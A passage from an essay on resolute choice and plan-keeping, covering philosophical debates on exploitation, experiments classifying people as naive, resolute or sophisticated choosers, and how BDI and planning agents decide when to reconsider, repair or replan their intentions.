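**Keeping the plan unless one prefers not to.** The conservative approach can help agents with incomplete preferences, such as Broome's Abraham, though it does not protect the candidate. If Abraham sets out intending to obey God, it keeps him from turning back at the foot of the mountain. Gustafsson doubts that rationality requires this approach. Applied to Abraham, his argument is that the only reason against planning to set out and then turn back was that staying at home was better. At the foot of the mountain, Abraham can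 no longer stay at home, so that reason no longer applies.

Scanlon and Chang could reply that Abraham's earlier decision matters because he has sufficient reason for either course. As Gustafsson reads him, Rabinowicz makes the more modest claim that an agent in such cases may rationally expect to follow its plan, even if dropping the plan would not be irrational. Abraham could then rely on that expectation when deciding whether to set out.

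In comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, Gustafsson adds that the danger of exploitation cannot by itself justify this policy, because an agent can also avoid exploitation by having complete preferences. This is fair for an agent that can easily complete its preferences, but Abraham may not be able to complete his.

### A useful ability or a requirement?

Rabinowicz agrees with McClennen that resolute agents with benign cycles escape exploitation, but denies that rationality requires them to be resolute. In his view, whether a decision is rational depends on what the agent believes and values when making it. Control over one's later decisions is a useful ability that people have to different degrees. It is usually stronger over short periods, and training can improve it. An agent that lacks it may do badly over time even though each of its decisions is rational.

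Rabinowicz supports this with a case in which an agent expects someone to brainwash it. The agent thinks there is a one in five chance that it will later give some claim a probability of 1/2. It also thinks that, if this happens, the claim's true probability will be 3/4, because the brainwashing will have made it too sceptical. A bookmaker offers three bets:

- The first costs 1 and pays 5 if the agent's probability does drop to 1/2.
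- The second costs 15 and pays 20 if the claim is true. The bookmaker refunds the 15 if the agent's probability does not drop to 1/2.
- After a drop to 1/2, the bookmaker offers to buy back the second bet for 10.

Each bet looks fair when the bookmaker offers it. If the agent's probability does not drop to 1/2, the agent loses 1 on the first bet and gets its money back on the second. If the probability does drop, the agent gains 4 on the first bet but loses 5 by selling the second, so it again loses 1. Foresight may not prevent this loss, because a sophisticated agent accepts all three offers if the bookmaker will make the last one whatever happens earlier and adds a small reward for each bet. A resolute agent would take the first two bets and refuse to sell. The agent was right to distrust its future judgement, so Rabinowicz concludes that a sure loss does not prove that an agent's attitudes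 are irrational.

The candidate's situation is different, because he does not expect his judgement to get worse. Rabinowicz grants this, but compares a person at different times to members of a family who share assets but decide separately. Suppose a wife prefers y to x and x to z, while her husband prefers z to y. A trader could charge her to swap x for y, charge him to swap y for z, and then charge her to swap z for x. The family has lost money even though neither spouse has cyclic preferences. Rabinowicz thinks that it would be good for them to coordinate, but that rationality does not require either of them to do so.

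Gustafsson rejects comparisons of this kind because people in such conflicts want different things, whereas the candidate has the same preferences at every offer and remembers what he has already done, so he should have no trouble coordinating with himself. If he still pays $20 for his own contract, Gustafsson blames the candidate's preferences, while McClennen would blame the candidate's habit of choosing afresh at every offer.

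Rabinowicz proposes a compromise that he calls "wise choice". A wise chooser picks the best plan among those it expects to carry out if it adopts them. A candidate who knows that he would refuse C at the third offer can plan to keep A. One who knows he would give in should pay the $20. A wise chooser still has to predict what it will do, but unlike the sophisticated chooser in the table, it allows for the effect of its own commitment when it does so.

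### A machine that executes its plan

Suppose an engineer builds a bargaining program that starts with contract A and a plan to refuse three offers. The program follows the plan without comparing the contracts again, so it keeps A and pays nothing.

Several of Gustafsson's objections concern the reasons an agent has at the third offer. He objects to choosing C's rival while preferring C, to caring about a plan for its own sake, and to treating an old decision as binding when the agent has no preference. The program can refuse C without having a reason to at that moment. In the same forum discussion, Gustafsson said he saw no reason why consequentialism would be less plausible for artificial agents than for others. He meant the view that only what the agent can still reach should matter. If he is right, the program's refusal may not be rational, but the program will still refuse. The engineer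 can justify the design by comparing the results of whole programs before the bargaining starts.

The objection about ability is also weaker here, because an engineer can leave out the code that would accept an offer, whereas a person who adopts a plan can usually still break it.

Gustafsson's point about added options applies fully to machines. Someone must choose to build the program to execute its plan before the first offer, and this may be expensive. The program will also refuse offers its owner would have wanted it to take, unless the plan allows for them. If the building and the missed offers cost more than $20 in total, the owner would do better with a program that pays the dean. In Rabinowicz's terms, the program built to execute its plan is a robot and not a resolute agent, since it makes no further decision that could go either way.

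Gustafsson's objection to revising preferences also applies here. An engineer who can choose the program's preferences could give it a consistent ranking of the three contracts. If the program ranked A first, it would refuse every offer without needing a plan, and the dean could not exploit it.

A program that compares its options again at each offer is closer to the human case. If it acts only on its current preferences and still prefers C to A, it will take C regardless of its plan. Its builder would have to make the plan affect the later choice, for example by giving the program a preference for keeping to plans or a rule that overrides its preferences.

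## Do people carry out plans they would no longer choose?

An engineer can write a program that refuses the dean's last offer without weighing it, but one objection to McClennen is that a person who now prefers the offer cannot refuse it. Part of this objection depends on how preference is defined. Economists often infer what people prefer from what they choose, and on that definition nobody ever chooses against a preference. The rest is a psychological claim that a person who now wants something else will take it, whatever she planned. Experiments can test this claim by looking for people who follow a plan they would reject if they faced the same options afresh.

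### Choosing before or after the draw

In *Dynamic Choice and the Common Ratio Effect*, Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (1998) tested four principles of dynamic choice with real money. They gave each group a different version of a common ratio problem, so they could compare groups but not sort individuals into types. They found that people violated timing independence, which requires someone to make the same choice whether she commits before a chance event or chooses after it. A group of resolute choosers would have satisfied this principle, because they do afterwards what they would have committed to beforehand. Hey and Paradiso reached a similar result in *Dynamic Choice and Timing-Independence* by measuring people's preferences among equivalent problems.

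Resolute choosers should violate separability instead. Cubitt, Ruiz-Martos and Starmer (2010), in *Are Bygones Bygones?*, tested that principle on 377 people, each of whom made at most one choice for real money, between £8 for certain and an 80% chance of £14. One group chose straight away. The others first had to pick squares on a screen and had a one in four chance of avoiding the losing squares and reaching the choice. Some picked one square from a set of eight that contained six losing squares, while others picked six squares from a set of eight that contained one.

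| Before the choice | People who chose | Took the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48 | 56% |
| One risk | 50 | 48% |
| Six risks | 46 | 52% |

The differences are small enough to be chance. But people in the last two groups had started with a 20% chance of £14 or a 25% chance of £8, and in hypothetical questions about similar pairs of bets, 88% of the participants preferred the riskier one. If the survivors had still been judging by the original odds, as Machina's agent does, many more of them should have gambled. Only 4 of the 144 people who made a choice mentioned earlier events when explaining it.

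This is strong evidence against preferences that depend on past risks, but weaker evidence against people's ability to keep to plans, because nobody had asked these people to make one. Machina's prediction also assumes that people treat a chain of chances as a single lottery with the probabilities multiplied together. *When Allais meets Ulysses* reports that people violate this assumption, and that the violations depend on how large the probabilities are.

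### Sorting individuals

Hey and Lotito (2007), in *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, tried to classify individuals as one of these three types. Fifty students at the University of York worked through 12 decision trees, in three sets of four. One tree had the same structure as McClennen's $2,400 example. A student could take a side bet with a 25% chance of £31 and £1 otherwise, or enter a lottery with a 25% chance of reaching a choice between £30 for certain and an 80% chance of £50. As in McClennen's example, a student with common ratio preferences would end up choosing the side bet if sophisticated, the certain money if naive and the gamble if resolute.

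A single choice like this proves little, since people in experiments change their answer to a repeated question about 25 to 35% of the time. Hey and Lotito therefore also had the students bid against each other for the right to play each tree. They fitted a model to each student's 12 choices and 12 bids that lets people give probabilities too much or too little weight. They fitted it three times, assuming the student was naive, resolute or sophisticated, and kept the version that fitted best.

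This method classified 25 students as naive, 20 as resolute and 5 as sophisticated. Among the 28 whose preferences clearly departed from expected utility, 15 were classified as naive, 12 as resolute and 1 as sophisticated. Some classifications were uncertain. One student, for example, had a 63% probability of being naive, 31% of being sophisticated and 6% of being resolute.

The bids help identify sophisticated students, who value a tree by what they expect to do in it. But the bids do not distinguish naive students from resolute ones, because both bid as if they will carry out the best plan. Only the choices in two trees of each set, six per student, can help tell those two types apart. Hey and Lotito fixed the random draws so that students would reach the later choices, and they admit that this was a deception.

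The researchers had expected resolve to be difficult and were surprised to find so much of it. The students had to spend 15 minutes on each set of trees before playing for real, and the researchers suggest that they used this time to work out a plan and then stuck to it. If so, people who have to choose quickly might be less resolute.

### Dividing forty euros

Hey and Panaccione (2009), in *Myopic, Naive, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, used a task that yields more information per choice. Each of 71 people in Rome used a slider to divide €40 between left and right, knowing the chance that each side would be drawn. A random draw then picked a side, and the money on the other side was lost. The person divided the remaining money between left and right again, and a second draw determined how much she won. She did this for 27 sets of probabilities and was paid for one of them, picked at random.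 The computer set the slider to a random position at each stage, so nobody could follow a plan just by leaving the slider alone.

Hey and Panaccione added a fourth type, who makes the first division as if no second one will follow. They call this type myopic, a word that other writers use for naive choosers. The table gives their calculations for one problem and one illustrative person, who underweights large chances of winning. Left has a 60% chance of coming up in the first draw and, if it does, an 80% chance in the second.

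| Type | Put on left at first | Put on left again | Share of remaining money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | €20.00 | €13.80 | 69% |
| Naive | €28.88 | €19.93 | 69% |
| Sophisticated | €24.69 | €17.04 | 69% |
| Resolute | €28.88 | €23.32 | 81% |

The first three types make a new decision at the second stage, so they divide whatever remains in the same proportion. The resolute type puts more on left because its plan requires it.

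The resolute model fitted best for 39 of the 71 people, the sophisticated model for 16, and a naive or myopic model for the other 16. But for 35 of the 71, no model fitted significantly better than all the others.

### When there is nothing to resist

That uncertainty is unavoidable for anyone whose preferences fit expected utility. Suppose a woman in the same problem always divides her money in proportion to the chances, which is the best policy for one common form of expected utility. At the start, left followed by left has a 48% chance and left followed by right has a 12% chance, so she plans €19.20 for the first outcome and €4.80 for the second, and puts €24 on left. If left comes up and she keeps to her plan, she next puts €19.20 on left. If she forgets the plan and divides the €24 afresh, she still puts €19.20 on left, because left now has an 80% chance.

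Someone who never wanted to depart from her plan would still make choices that fit the resolute model perfectly. Of Hey and Panaccione's 39 resolute people, only 24 had preferences that differed significantly from expected utility, so the other 15 may never have wanted to depart from their plans.

Even the 24 may not have carried out a plan they would no longer choose. The model's prediction that they would have wanted a different division at the second stage assumes that they would have weighted the remaining probabilities as if the problem were new. Georgalos (2020), in *Dynamic Decision Making under Ambiguity*, points out that someone who commits to a plan makes the same choices as someone who revises her beliefs in a way that keeps the plan attractive.

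Experimenters also can't easily observe the plan. Hey and Lotito explain that if experimenters only ask people what they intend to do, people have no incentive to answer honestly, and the question may prompt them to plan when they otherwise wouldn't. If experimenters hold people to their answers, the experiment becomes one about precommitment.

### Newer studies with unknown odds

Two later experiments treated expected utility as a separate category. Georgalos had 58 people divide tokens among three colours while a transparent machine tumbled 20 balls too fast to count. They were then told one colour that the drawn ball was not, and could divide their remaining tokens again. Each person did this 60 times. Caferra, Hey and colleagues, in *Dynamic inconsistency under ambiguity*, repeated Hey and Panaccione's task with 35 new problems, in which people estimated the odds from boxes of flickering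 coloured squares. They paid one group of 58 students according to the results and told another 58 that the money was hypothetical.

| Study | Resolute | Sophisticated | Naive or myopic | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hey and Lotito | 20 | 5 | 25 | no separate category |
| Hey and Panaccione | 39 | 16 | 16 | no separate category |
| Georgalos | 3 | 18 | 9 | 28 |
| Caferra and colleagues, paid | 21 | 1 | 3 | 33 |
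| Caferra and colleagues, unpaid | 14 | 0 | 5 | 39 |

About half or more of the people in the newer studies had preferences that would never give them a reason to abandon a plan. The share of the rest who were resolute varies widely between studies. If we leave out everyone who might fit expected utility, it is 24 of 35 in Hey and Panaccione's experiment, 3 of 30 in Georgalos's, and 21 of 25 in the paid group of Caferra and colleagues.

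Unknown odds cannot explain the gap, because both newer experiments used them, but the statistical fitting may explain some of it. The model that Caferra and colleagues fitted to resolute people includes expected utility as a special case, so it should fit everyone about as well as expected utility does. Yet it fit worst of the four models for 59% of the paid group, often by a wide margin, which suggests that the fitting procedure sometimes failed to find the best parameter values. Their count of resolute people is therefore less reliable than it looks.

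In *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity*, Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues (2020) checked dynamic consistency and separability directly by having people choose both before and after they received a signal about an urn. Most people who were indifferent to unknown odds followed both principles, while most of those who disliked unknown odds violated at least one.

### Plans that name their moment

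Psychologists have studied follow-through by asking some people to make a specific plan and comparing them with people who have only a goal. Such a plan, called an implementation intention, has an "if" part that specifies when and where to act and a "then" part that specifies how (Gollwitzer and Oettingen, 2011). Someone who wants to exercise more might decide that if she gets home from work on a Tuesday, she will put on her running shoes. The plan links the situation to the response, so she doesn't have to decide again when she gets home.

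Gollwitzer and Sheeran (2006), in *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement*, combined 94 tests with more than 8,000 participants. On average, people with implementation intentions scored 0.65 standard deviations higher on achieving their goals (d = 0.65) than people without them. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with such a plan did better than about 74% of the people without one. Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer (2025), in *The when and how of planning*, extended the analysis to 642 tests and found effects from d = 0.27 to 0.66 across thoughts, feelings and behaviour. The effects were larger when the plan had an if-then form, when people were highly motivated and when they rehearsed the plan.

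The benefit of rehearsal fits Holton's view that people can keep a resolution in mind without reopening it. But these studies mostly do not show people acting against what they currently prefer. Someone who forgets to exercise, or misses the chance, may still want to exercise, and a plan that reminds her at the right moment will help without requiring any resolve. The finding that plans work best for people who badly want the goal also supports this reading.

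An if-then plan also requires little self-knowledge. The runner has to foresee that she will come home on Tuesday, but not what she will feel like doing then. But to plan for a temptation, she has to know which temptations are likely to stop her.

### Paying for a rope

Some people don't rely on their resolve. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006, *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*) worked with a bank in the Philippines that offered a new savings account to 710 randomly chosen clients. Those who opened one could not withdraw their money until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen, and they got nothing in return for this restriction. Of the 710, 202 opened an account. Women were more likely to open one if, in an earlier survey, they had shown less patience in choices about the present than in choices about the future. After a year, average savings had grown by 81 percentage points more among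 clients offered the account than among a comparison group.

A client who was sure she would leave her savings alone had little reason to lock them up, so the demand for these accounts suggests that some people predict their own deviations and do not trust a plan to prevent them. The 508 clients who did not open one are harder to interpret, because they may have been naive, resolute or free of present bias, or they may have wanted to keep the money available for emergencies, as Strotz would have expected.

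### Feasible for whom?

The laboratory results count against the claim that nobody can choose resolutely. In Hey and Panaccione's experiment, 18 people's preferences differed significantly from expected utility and fitted the resolute model significantly better than any other model. These people might have had path-sensitive preferences, in which case they didn't need to override anything. But the people who picked squares in Cubitt and colleagues' 2010 experiment showed no sign of such preferences, which makes it somewhat more likely that the 18 were keeping to plans. This inference is tentative because the two experiments used different people and different tasks.

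These experiments also tested resolve where it should be easiest, because participants had to stick to a division of money for a minute or so, without craving or fatigue. Someone who can do that may still take the second glass of wine. The savings study comes closer to testing resolve against temptation, and more than a quarter of its clients accepted a restriction.

These findings do not show whether resolute choice is rational. More than half of the participants in the 2010 experiment showed the common ratio pattern in their hypothetical choices, but Gustafsson would not accept the pattern's popularity as a defence of it. He could accept all of the findings and still hold that the resolute subjects chose wrongly at the second stage. McClennen could grant that sophisticated choice was the most common response among Georgalos's subjects who departed from expected utility, but say that they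 did worse than they needed to. Hey and Panaccione decline to say which of a person's conflicting preferences are the true ones.

The evidence bears on a premise of McClennen's argument, that agents can carry out plans they would not choose afresh. But Rabinowicz's wise chooser needs to know whether it has this ability itself, and the share of resolute students in Rome is poor evidence of that.

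## How have artificial planners been built to keep their plans, and when should they reconsider?

A person has to learn from experience how well she keeps to her plans, but the designer of an artificial planner can decide in advance how firmly it will keep to its plans. A planner that reconsiders too readily will spend its time thinking instead of acting, while one that hardly ever reconsiders will carry on with plans that no longer make sense.

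Much of the work on this balance concerns BDI agents, programs that grew out of Bratman's theory and represent beliefs, desires and intentions separately. Rao and Georgeff (1995) recommended them for systems that were difficult and expensive to build with conventional software, including air traffic control, telecommunications networks and space vehicles.

### The 1988 architecture

In 1988, the AI researchers David Israel and Martha Pollack helped Bratman turn his theory into a design for a machine. In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, the three objected that most AI planners worked out a whole plan in advance and assumed that the world would not change in the meantime. Decision theory took the list of options as given. A real agent has to find its options as well as weigh them, and the world changes while it does so.

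Their design later became known as IRMA, short for Intelligent Resource-bounded Machine Architecture. It has a library of recipes, which are ways of getting things done that the agent knows about, and a separate store for the plans it has actually adopted. Four processes work on these plans:

- The means-end reasoner proposes ways to fill the gaps in adopted plans.
- The opportunity analyser proposes new options when the agent notices a change in its surroundings.
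- The filter blocks options that conflict with adopted plans, unless an override lets them through.
- Deliberation weighs the remaining options against each other and adds the winner to the agent's plans.

The paper's example is Rosie, an imaginary robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie has several jobs to do, and the first is to fix a faulty video display. The job passes through the design as follows:

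1. Rosie adopts the plan to fix the display. The plan is partial, since it doesn't yet include a method.
2. The means-end reasoner looks for one. Rosie believes that picture tubes often burn out, so it settles on replacing the tube and brings a new one along.
3. When Rosie arrives, it sees that someone has turned the contrast all the way down. The opportunity analyser proposes turning it up.
4. This option conflicts with the intention to fix the display by replacing the tube, so the compatibility filter blocks it.
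5. The override checks the same option in parallel. It is set to respond to cheap alternatives to a new tube, so it sends the option to deliberation and reopens the intention to replace the tube.
6. Deliberation favours the contrast control. Rosie drops the intention to replace the tube but keeps the larger plan to fix the display.

The override determines only what Rosie deliberates about, so she could still have favoured the new tube after deliberating. Bratman and his co-authors call Rosie cautious when a conflicting option triggers the override and bold when it does not. They describe five other visits to show that neither caution nor boldness is always best.

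| What Rosie finds | Reconsiders? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The contrast is turned down | Yes | Rosie switches to a much cheaper repair, so caution pays |
| The old tube is repairable | Yes | Repair is slightly better, but deciding costs more than Rosie gains |
| The old tube is repairable but likely to fail again | Yes | Rosie keeps its plan and has wasted time |
| There is a spare tube, worse than Rosie's | No | Rosie saves time, so boldness pays |
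| There is a spare tube, slightly better and easy to compare | No | Rosie misses a worthwhile gain |
| There is a spare tube, slightly better but slow to compare | No | Rosie misses a small gain but has time for more important work, so boldness pays |

No designer can avoid all the bad cases. If tubes are expensive, it makes sense for Rosie to reconsider whenever an alternative to a new tube turns up, even though it will sometimes waste time on an old tube that isn't worth repairing. Rosie should ignore spare tubes if they are nearly all alike, although it will sometimes pass up a better one. An override that responded only when a change of plan was worthwhile would make deliberation unnecessary, since the agent could accept every option it let through.

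The filter must also take much less computation than deliberation. It might check only whether two acts would overlap in time or place. Such a simple filter may be "leaky", letting through some options that conflict with the plan, or "clogged", blocking some that do not.

Bratman and colleagues let the agent reason on the assumption that it will do what it plans, and none of the four processes forecasts Rosie's later choices. They suggest that the agent might eventually adjust its override, making it less sensitive after too much fruitless deliberation and more sensitive after too many missed opportunities. Rosie would need a record of how its past decisions to reconsider had turned out to make these adjustments.

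### When an agent may drop a goal

A program also needs a rule for when to give up. Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), based their account of intention on the conditions under which an agent can drop a goal. Their central notion is a persistent goal. An agent has a persistent goal to bring something about if three things hold:

- it believes that the thing is not yet true;
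- it has chosen that the thing should become true later;
- it will not abandon that choice until it believes either that the thing is true or that it never will be.

If Rosie has a persistent goal of getting the display to work, it will keep trying until it believes that the display works or that nobody can fix it. *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) describes this as fanatical commitment. Cohen and Levesque also allowed a weaker kind, which the agent may drop under further conditions the designer specifies. For instance, Rosie might give up if it learns that the owner has thrown the terminal away.

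Cohen and Levesque defined intentions in terms of beliefs and goals over time. Rao and Georgeff instead treated intention as a separate attitude, as Bratman does. In their model, an agent's beliefs describe trees of possible futures, its goals pick out the branches it would like to follow, and its intentions pick out those it has committed to trying to follow.

This separation lets an agent intend something without intending its side effects. A patient may believe that having a tooth filled always hurts, and intend to have it filled without intending to be in pain. The distinction matters in a machine that persists with its intentions, because if it also intended the pain, it would have a reason to refuse an anaesthetic.

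Rao and Georgeff then distinguished three kinds of commitment by when the agent drops an intention.

| Commitment | The agent drops an intention when |
|---|---|
| Blind | it believes it has achieved what it intended |
| Single-minded | it believes it has achieved it, or no longer believes it can |
| Open-minded | it believes it has achieved it, or no longer has it as a goal |

A blind agent whose display is beyond repair will keep trying to fix it forever. A single-minded agent will stop once it no longer thinks it can succeed. An open-minded agent will stop then too, because in this model an agent cannot have a goal it believes it cannot achieve. It will also stop if it no longer wants the display fixed.

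Only open-minded commitment responds to a preference reversal. In the half-finished project from the opening section, the agent at time 1 would rather take 6 immediately than wait for 10. Finishing is still possible, so a blind or single-minded agent finishes. If the reversal has removed finishing from its goals, an open-minded agent abandons the project, as the naive chooser did. A designer can protect the project by choosing single-minded commitment, but this also prevents the agent from dropping it after a sensible change of mind. The rule treats the two cases the same because in both, finishing is still possible and the agent no longer wants it.

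### Bratman's conjecture about machines

Bratman thought McClennen's view might suit machines better than people, because designers can choose a machine's rules for reconsidering plans by their results. To avoid rule-worship, he had restricted his own theory so that people must reconsider in obvious cases.

Rule-worship is a problem only for reflective agents, who look for a justification for each act as well as for their rules. A machine's designer has to justify only the rule. If machines that always keep certain plans do better over time, the designer can build them that way, and nobody has to act against an argument they accept. In McClennen's version of the toxin puzzle, where a scanner checks for the capacity to follow through, a machine built to keep profitable plans would win the million dollars and then drink the toxin.

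Bratman thought the designer should give the machine an exception for obvious cases if and only if it improved the results.

In *Planning and the Stability of Intention: A Comment*, Laura DeHelian and McClennen (1993) reject the contrast between people and machines. They argue that Bratman misidentified McClennen's position, which was a third view of planning and not Bratman's theory with the restriction removed. They say that this third view also reduces the problem of rule-worship, and that nothing in Bratman's main account of plans prevents him from adopting it. This third view gives no reason to hold people and machines to different standards.

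*Strategies, scheduling effects, and the stability of intentions* (1992) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. It argues that any system that takes time to reason has to schedule its thinking, and that its intentions are stable partly because of that schedule. It also argues that people cannot override all their rules of reasoning by reflecting on them. If that is right, the ability to question one's own reasoning does not separate people from machines.

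Bratman's argument seems to depend on whether an agent is reflective, not whether it is artificial. The argument works for Rosie, which never examines the reasons for its override settings. A machine that could examine those reasons would face the same problem as a person, unless its designer also prevented it from acting on what it found.

### Bold and cautious agents in a changing world

How well a rule for keeping plans works depends on the agent's environment. Pollack and Ringuette (1990), in *Introducing the Tileworld*, built a simulation to study this. A simulated robot scores points by pushing tiles into holes on a grid, and new holes appear as it works. Researchers can change both how the robot reasons and how its world behaves.

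In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, Kinny and Georgeff (1991) used a simpler version in which the agent fills a hole just by reaching it. They compared cautious agents, which deliberated again at every clock tick, with intermediate agents, which did so after a fixed number of ticks, and bold agents, which waited until they had carried out their current intention. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because they did not waste time reconsidering. Cautious agents did best when it changed very quickly.

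A later experiment shows roughly where the advantage shifts. In *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, Schut and Wooldridge (2001) placed a single agent on a 20-by-20 grid where every hole was worth 10 points. They varied the world's speed relative to the agent from 1 to 80 and ran 25 trials of 15,000 time steps in each condition. They measured effectiveness as the agent's score divided by the highest possible score.

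When planning took no time, the bold agent did better up to a speed of about 28, and the cautious agent did better beyond that. When forming a plan took four time steps, the cautious agent's performance fell the most, because it planned again after every move and so spent about four-fifths of its time planning.

Both agents follow the same schedule however fast their world changes. Schut and Wooldridge wanted an agent that could adjust its commitment as it went along, so they adapted a method by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald that treats deliberating as one of the actions an agent can choose. At each moment, the agent compares the estimated value of deliberating with that of carrying out the next step of its plan, and does whichever is worth more.

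Working out the exact value of deliberating could take longer than the deliberation itself, so in the Tileworld the agent uses a rough estimate. It keeps going if

distance to the intended hole < average distance to a square on the grid ÷ estimated number of new holes

Suppose the agent's hole is 6 steps away and the average square is 10 steps away. The agent does not see new holes appear, so it uses their usual rate to estimate how many have appeared since it last deliberated. If it estimates one, it compares 6 with 10 and keeps going. If it estimates two, it compares 6 with 5 and deliberates.

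When planning took no time, this adaptive agent beat both of the others, however fast the world changed. As planning took longer, its score moved closer to the bold agent's, but it needed far fewer moves to reach that score. It kept to its plans less when the world changed faster and when planning took longer. Schut and Wooldridge explain that more happens in the world while a slow agent is planning, so its plans go out of date sooner.

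The researchers gave the agent the rate at which holes appear, and that rate never changed. In a less familiar world, the agent would first have to learn this rate. But the agent did not need to predict its own later choices, because it estimated how much the world had changed since it made its plan.

### A cheap check for better options

In *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, the philosopher Fabrizio Cariani (2024) doubts that this estimate measures the value of deliberating, because it ignores how many points the holes are worth and whether any new hole is close by. It also makes an agent at the edge of the grid more likely to keep its plan, because the average square is farther away. He would rather develop the override from the 1988 design, which left the override's contents open.

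Pollack and Ringuette had already tried a simple version. Their override triggers deliberation when a new hole is worth more than the current one by at least a set margin. The agent then deliberates using a fuller measure, which divides a hole's score by the sum of the agent's distance from the hole and twice the distance from the hole to each tile it needs. In the following example, three holes need one tile each, and the override responds to a difference of more than 3 points.

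| Hole | Points | Steps from agent | Steps from hole to tile | Value in deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 6 | 4 | 1 | 6 ÷ (4 + 2) = 1 |
| Distant | 10 | 16 | 2 | 10 ÷ (16 + 4) = 0.5 |
| Nearby | 6 | 1 | 1 | 6 ÷ (1 + 2) = 2 |

The distant hole triggers the override because it is worth 4 more points, but the planner rejects it after deliberating. The nearby hole has twice the value of the current one but doesn't trigger the override, because it offers no extra points.

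An obvious remedy would be to compare the overall values of the holes. But the agent would then be doing most of its deliberation just to decide whether to deliberate. Cariani therefore proposes checking separately each factor that affects an option's value and that the agent already knows, or can estimate at almost no cost. The agent should reconsider if an incompatible option is better than the current one on any of these factors by more than a set amount:

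(alternative's score on a factor) − (current option's score on that factor) > threshold for that factor

If nearness is one of the factors and its threshold is 2 steps, the nearby hole now triggers the override because it is 3 steps closer. The distant hole still triggers it too. That false alarm uses some of the agent's time but does not change its plan, since deliberation determines whether the plan changes.

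The agent makes this comparison only with the option it has already chosen for the same question. It compares a new hole with the current hole as an answer to "which hole next?", but not with a plan to recharge the battery afterwards. Cariani also excludes any factor that would take real work to assess, so the agent will miss some improvements that only careful thought would reveal. He accepts this in exchange for stable plans.

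The proposal covers more tasks than a rule about points, but someone still has to choose the factors and thresholds. Cariani says researchers need to test it against its rivals in simulations. It may also require a limited self-model. Cariani suggests that an agent whose values are too complicated to break into factors could also keep a rough model of them. The override would use the model, while deliberation would use the values themselves. The model would describe what the agent wants now rather than forecast what it will choose later.

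### Repairing a plan or replacing it

Sometimes an agent has to change its plan because part of it no longer works. A traveller whose flight is cancelled could repair the plan by finding another flight and keeping the hotel and the meetings, or replan the whole trip. In 2006, Maria Fox and colleagues compared repair and replanning in automated planners. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (Tewari, 2026) reports that on one set of delivery problems, repair changed 8.9% of the actions in the first step of the original plan, while replanning changed 66.0%. Fox and her colleagues valued keeping a plan stable because observers and cooperating agents rely on it.

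Tewari turns this idea into a model of when to repair. The model measures damage by the share of the remaining actions that are broken or depend on a broken one. The agent then compares the value of three responses:

- Repair = V − loss of quality − cost of repair − σ × (changes made by repair)
- Replan = V − cost of replanning − σ × (changes made by replanning)
- Abandon = W

Here V is the value of the best plan still available, W is what the agent gets by giving up, and σ is the penalty for each change to the plan, representing the trouble the change causes other people or agents who have relied on the plan or approved it. Repair changes less of the plan than replanning does, but it becomes harder and gives a worse result as the damage increases. If replanning is worth at least as much as giving up, the agent should therefore repair when the damage is below some threshold and replan when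 it is above. If σ is large enough, it should repair however bad the damage is.

These figures use Tewari's illustrative settings for a plan of 30 actions, with V at 40 and half of the plan damaged. Repair has a cost of 2.6, lowers quality by 2.8 and makes about 4 changes, while replanning makes 24. Giving up is worth 20, so it is never the best response here.

| Cost of replanning | Price per change | Value of repair | Value of replanning |
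|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 34.6 | 37.0 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 33.4 | 29.8 |
| 0 | 0 | 34.6 | 40.0 |
| 0 | 0.3 | 33.4 | 32.8 |

When changes carry no penalty, replanning is better in both cases. With a penalty of 0.3 per change, the agent should keep the repaired plan even if replanning takes no effort, although a fresh plan would work better if the penalty were ignored. If replanning takes no effort and nobody relies on the plan, the agent should replan after any damage, unless small repairs also take no effort and work just as well. Tewari concludes that as planning takes less effort, designers will have to penalize agents for changing their plans, or the agents will replace their plans at almost every disturbance.

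This fits Bratman's two reasons for making plans, to save deliberation and to help people coordinate. When planning takes little effort, the first reason is weaker but the second still holds. Pollack and Ringuette made part of this point in 1990, noting that an agent may not need a separate filter if deliberation is very simple.

The structure of a plan also affects when to replace it. If 30 actions form a single chain in which each depends on the one before, one broken action affects 15.5 actions on average, counting itself. If they form three separate chains of 10, it affects 5.5 on average, and if they are all independent, it affects only itself. An agent can therefore keep more of its plan when one action fails by arranging the work so that fewer actions depend on each other.

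When disruptions keep coming, the agent in Tewari's model often does best to keep a slightly outdated plan for a while. It would not choose that plan if it were starting afresh, but it would lose more than it gained by changing it. Bratman's theatregoer kept her plan for much the same reason. Tewari also assumes that each repair makes the plan harder to run, so after enough repairs the agent should rebuild it.

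Before choosing a response, the agent may have to find out how badly a disruption has damaged its plan. In the model, this diagnosis is worthwhile only if the result could change what the agent does. If disruptions in some setting almost always destroy most of a plan, and replanning is better than giving up, the agent should skip the diagnosis and replan.

Tewari proves these results and checks them by computer, but does not test them on working agents. He is at Omega Venture Partners, an AI-focused investment firm, and discloses that he may hold investments that the paper's themes could affect. His conclusion about free replanning assumes that a fresh plan is the best one available. In Schut and Wooldridge's experiment, planning took no time and nobody relied on the agent's plans, yet the bold agent did better than the cautious one when the world changed slowly. This may be because their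 agents always headed for the nearest hole, which does not always lead to the highest score, so a newer plan was not necessarily better.

The model also keeps the agent's values fixed, so events can break the plan, but the agent's preferences cannot reverse while it carries the plan out. The half-finished project shows why this matters. At time 1, the agent can replan without penalty, no one else depends on the project, and nothing has gone wrong with the plan. But the agent now prefers to abandon the project and take the 6, so if it always replans, it ends up with 6 instead of 10.

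## Do language-model agents carry out the plans they adopt?

The designer of a BDI agent writes a rule for when the agent should drop an intention. Agents that run on a large language model usually have no such rule. Their plan is a passage in the text that the model reads before each action, along with file contents, error messages and a record of its earlier actions. In ReAct, a common design, the model reasons briefly, takes one action, reads the result and repeats. It can depart from the plan at any step, and nothing in the surrounding software prevents this.

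### Declared plans and executed plans

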